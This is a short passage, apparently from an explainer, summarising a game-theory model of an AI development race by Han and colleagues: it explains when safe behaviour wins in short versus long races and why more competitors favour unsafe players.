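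The disaster in this version harms only the unsafe player, though Han and colleagues report that sharing the harm doesn't change the result for short races. In a longer race, where the prize is far off and most of the players' gains come from individual rounds, safe behaviour wins out much more often, and society may sometimes gain from more risk-taking. In a short race, adding competitors eliminates the range in which safety wins out, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe player, who then wins.
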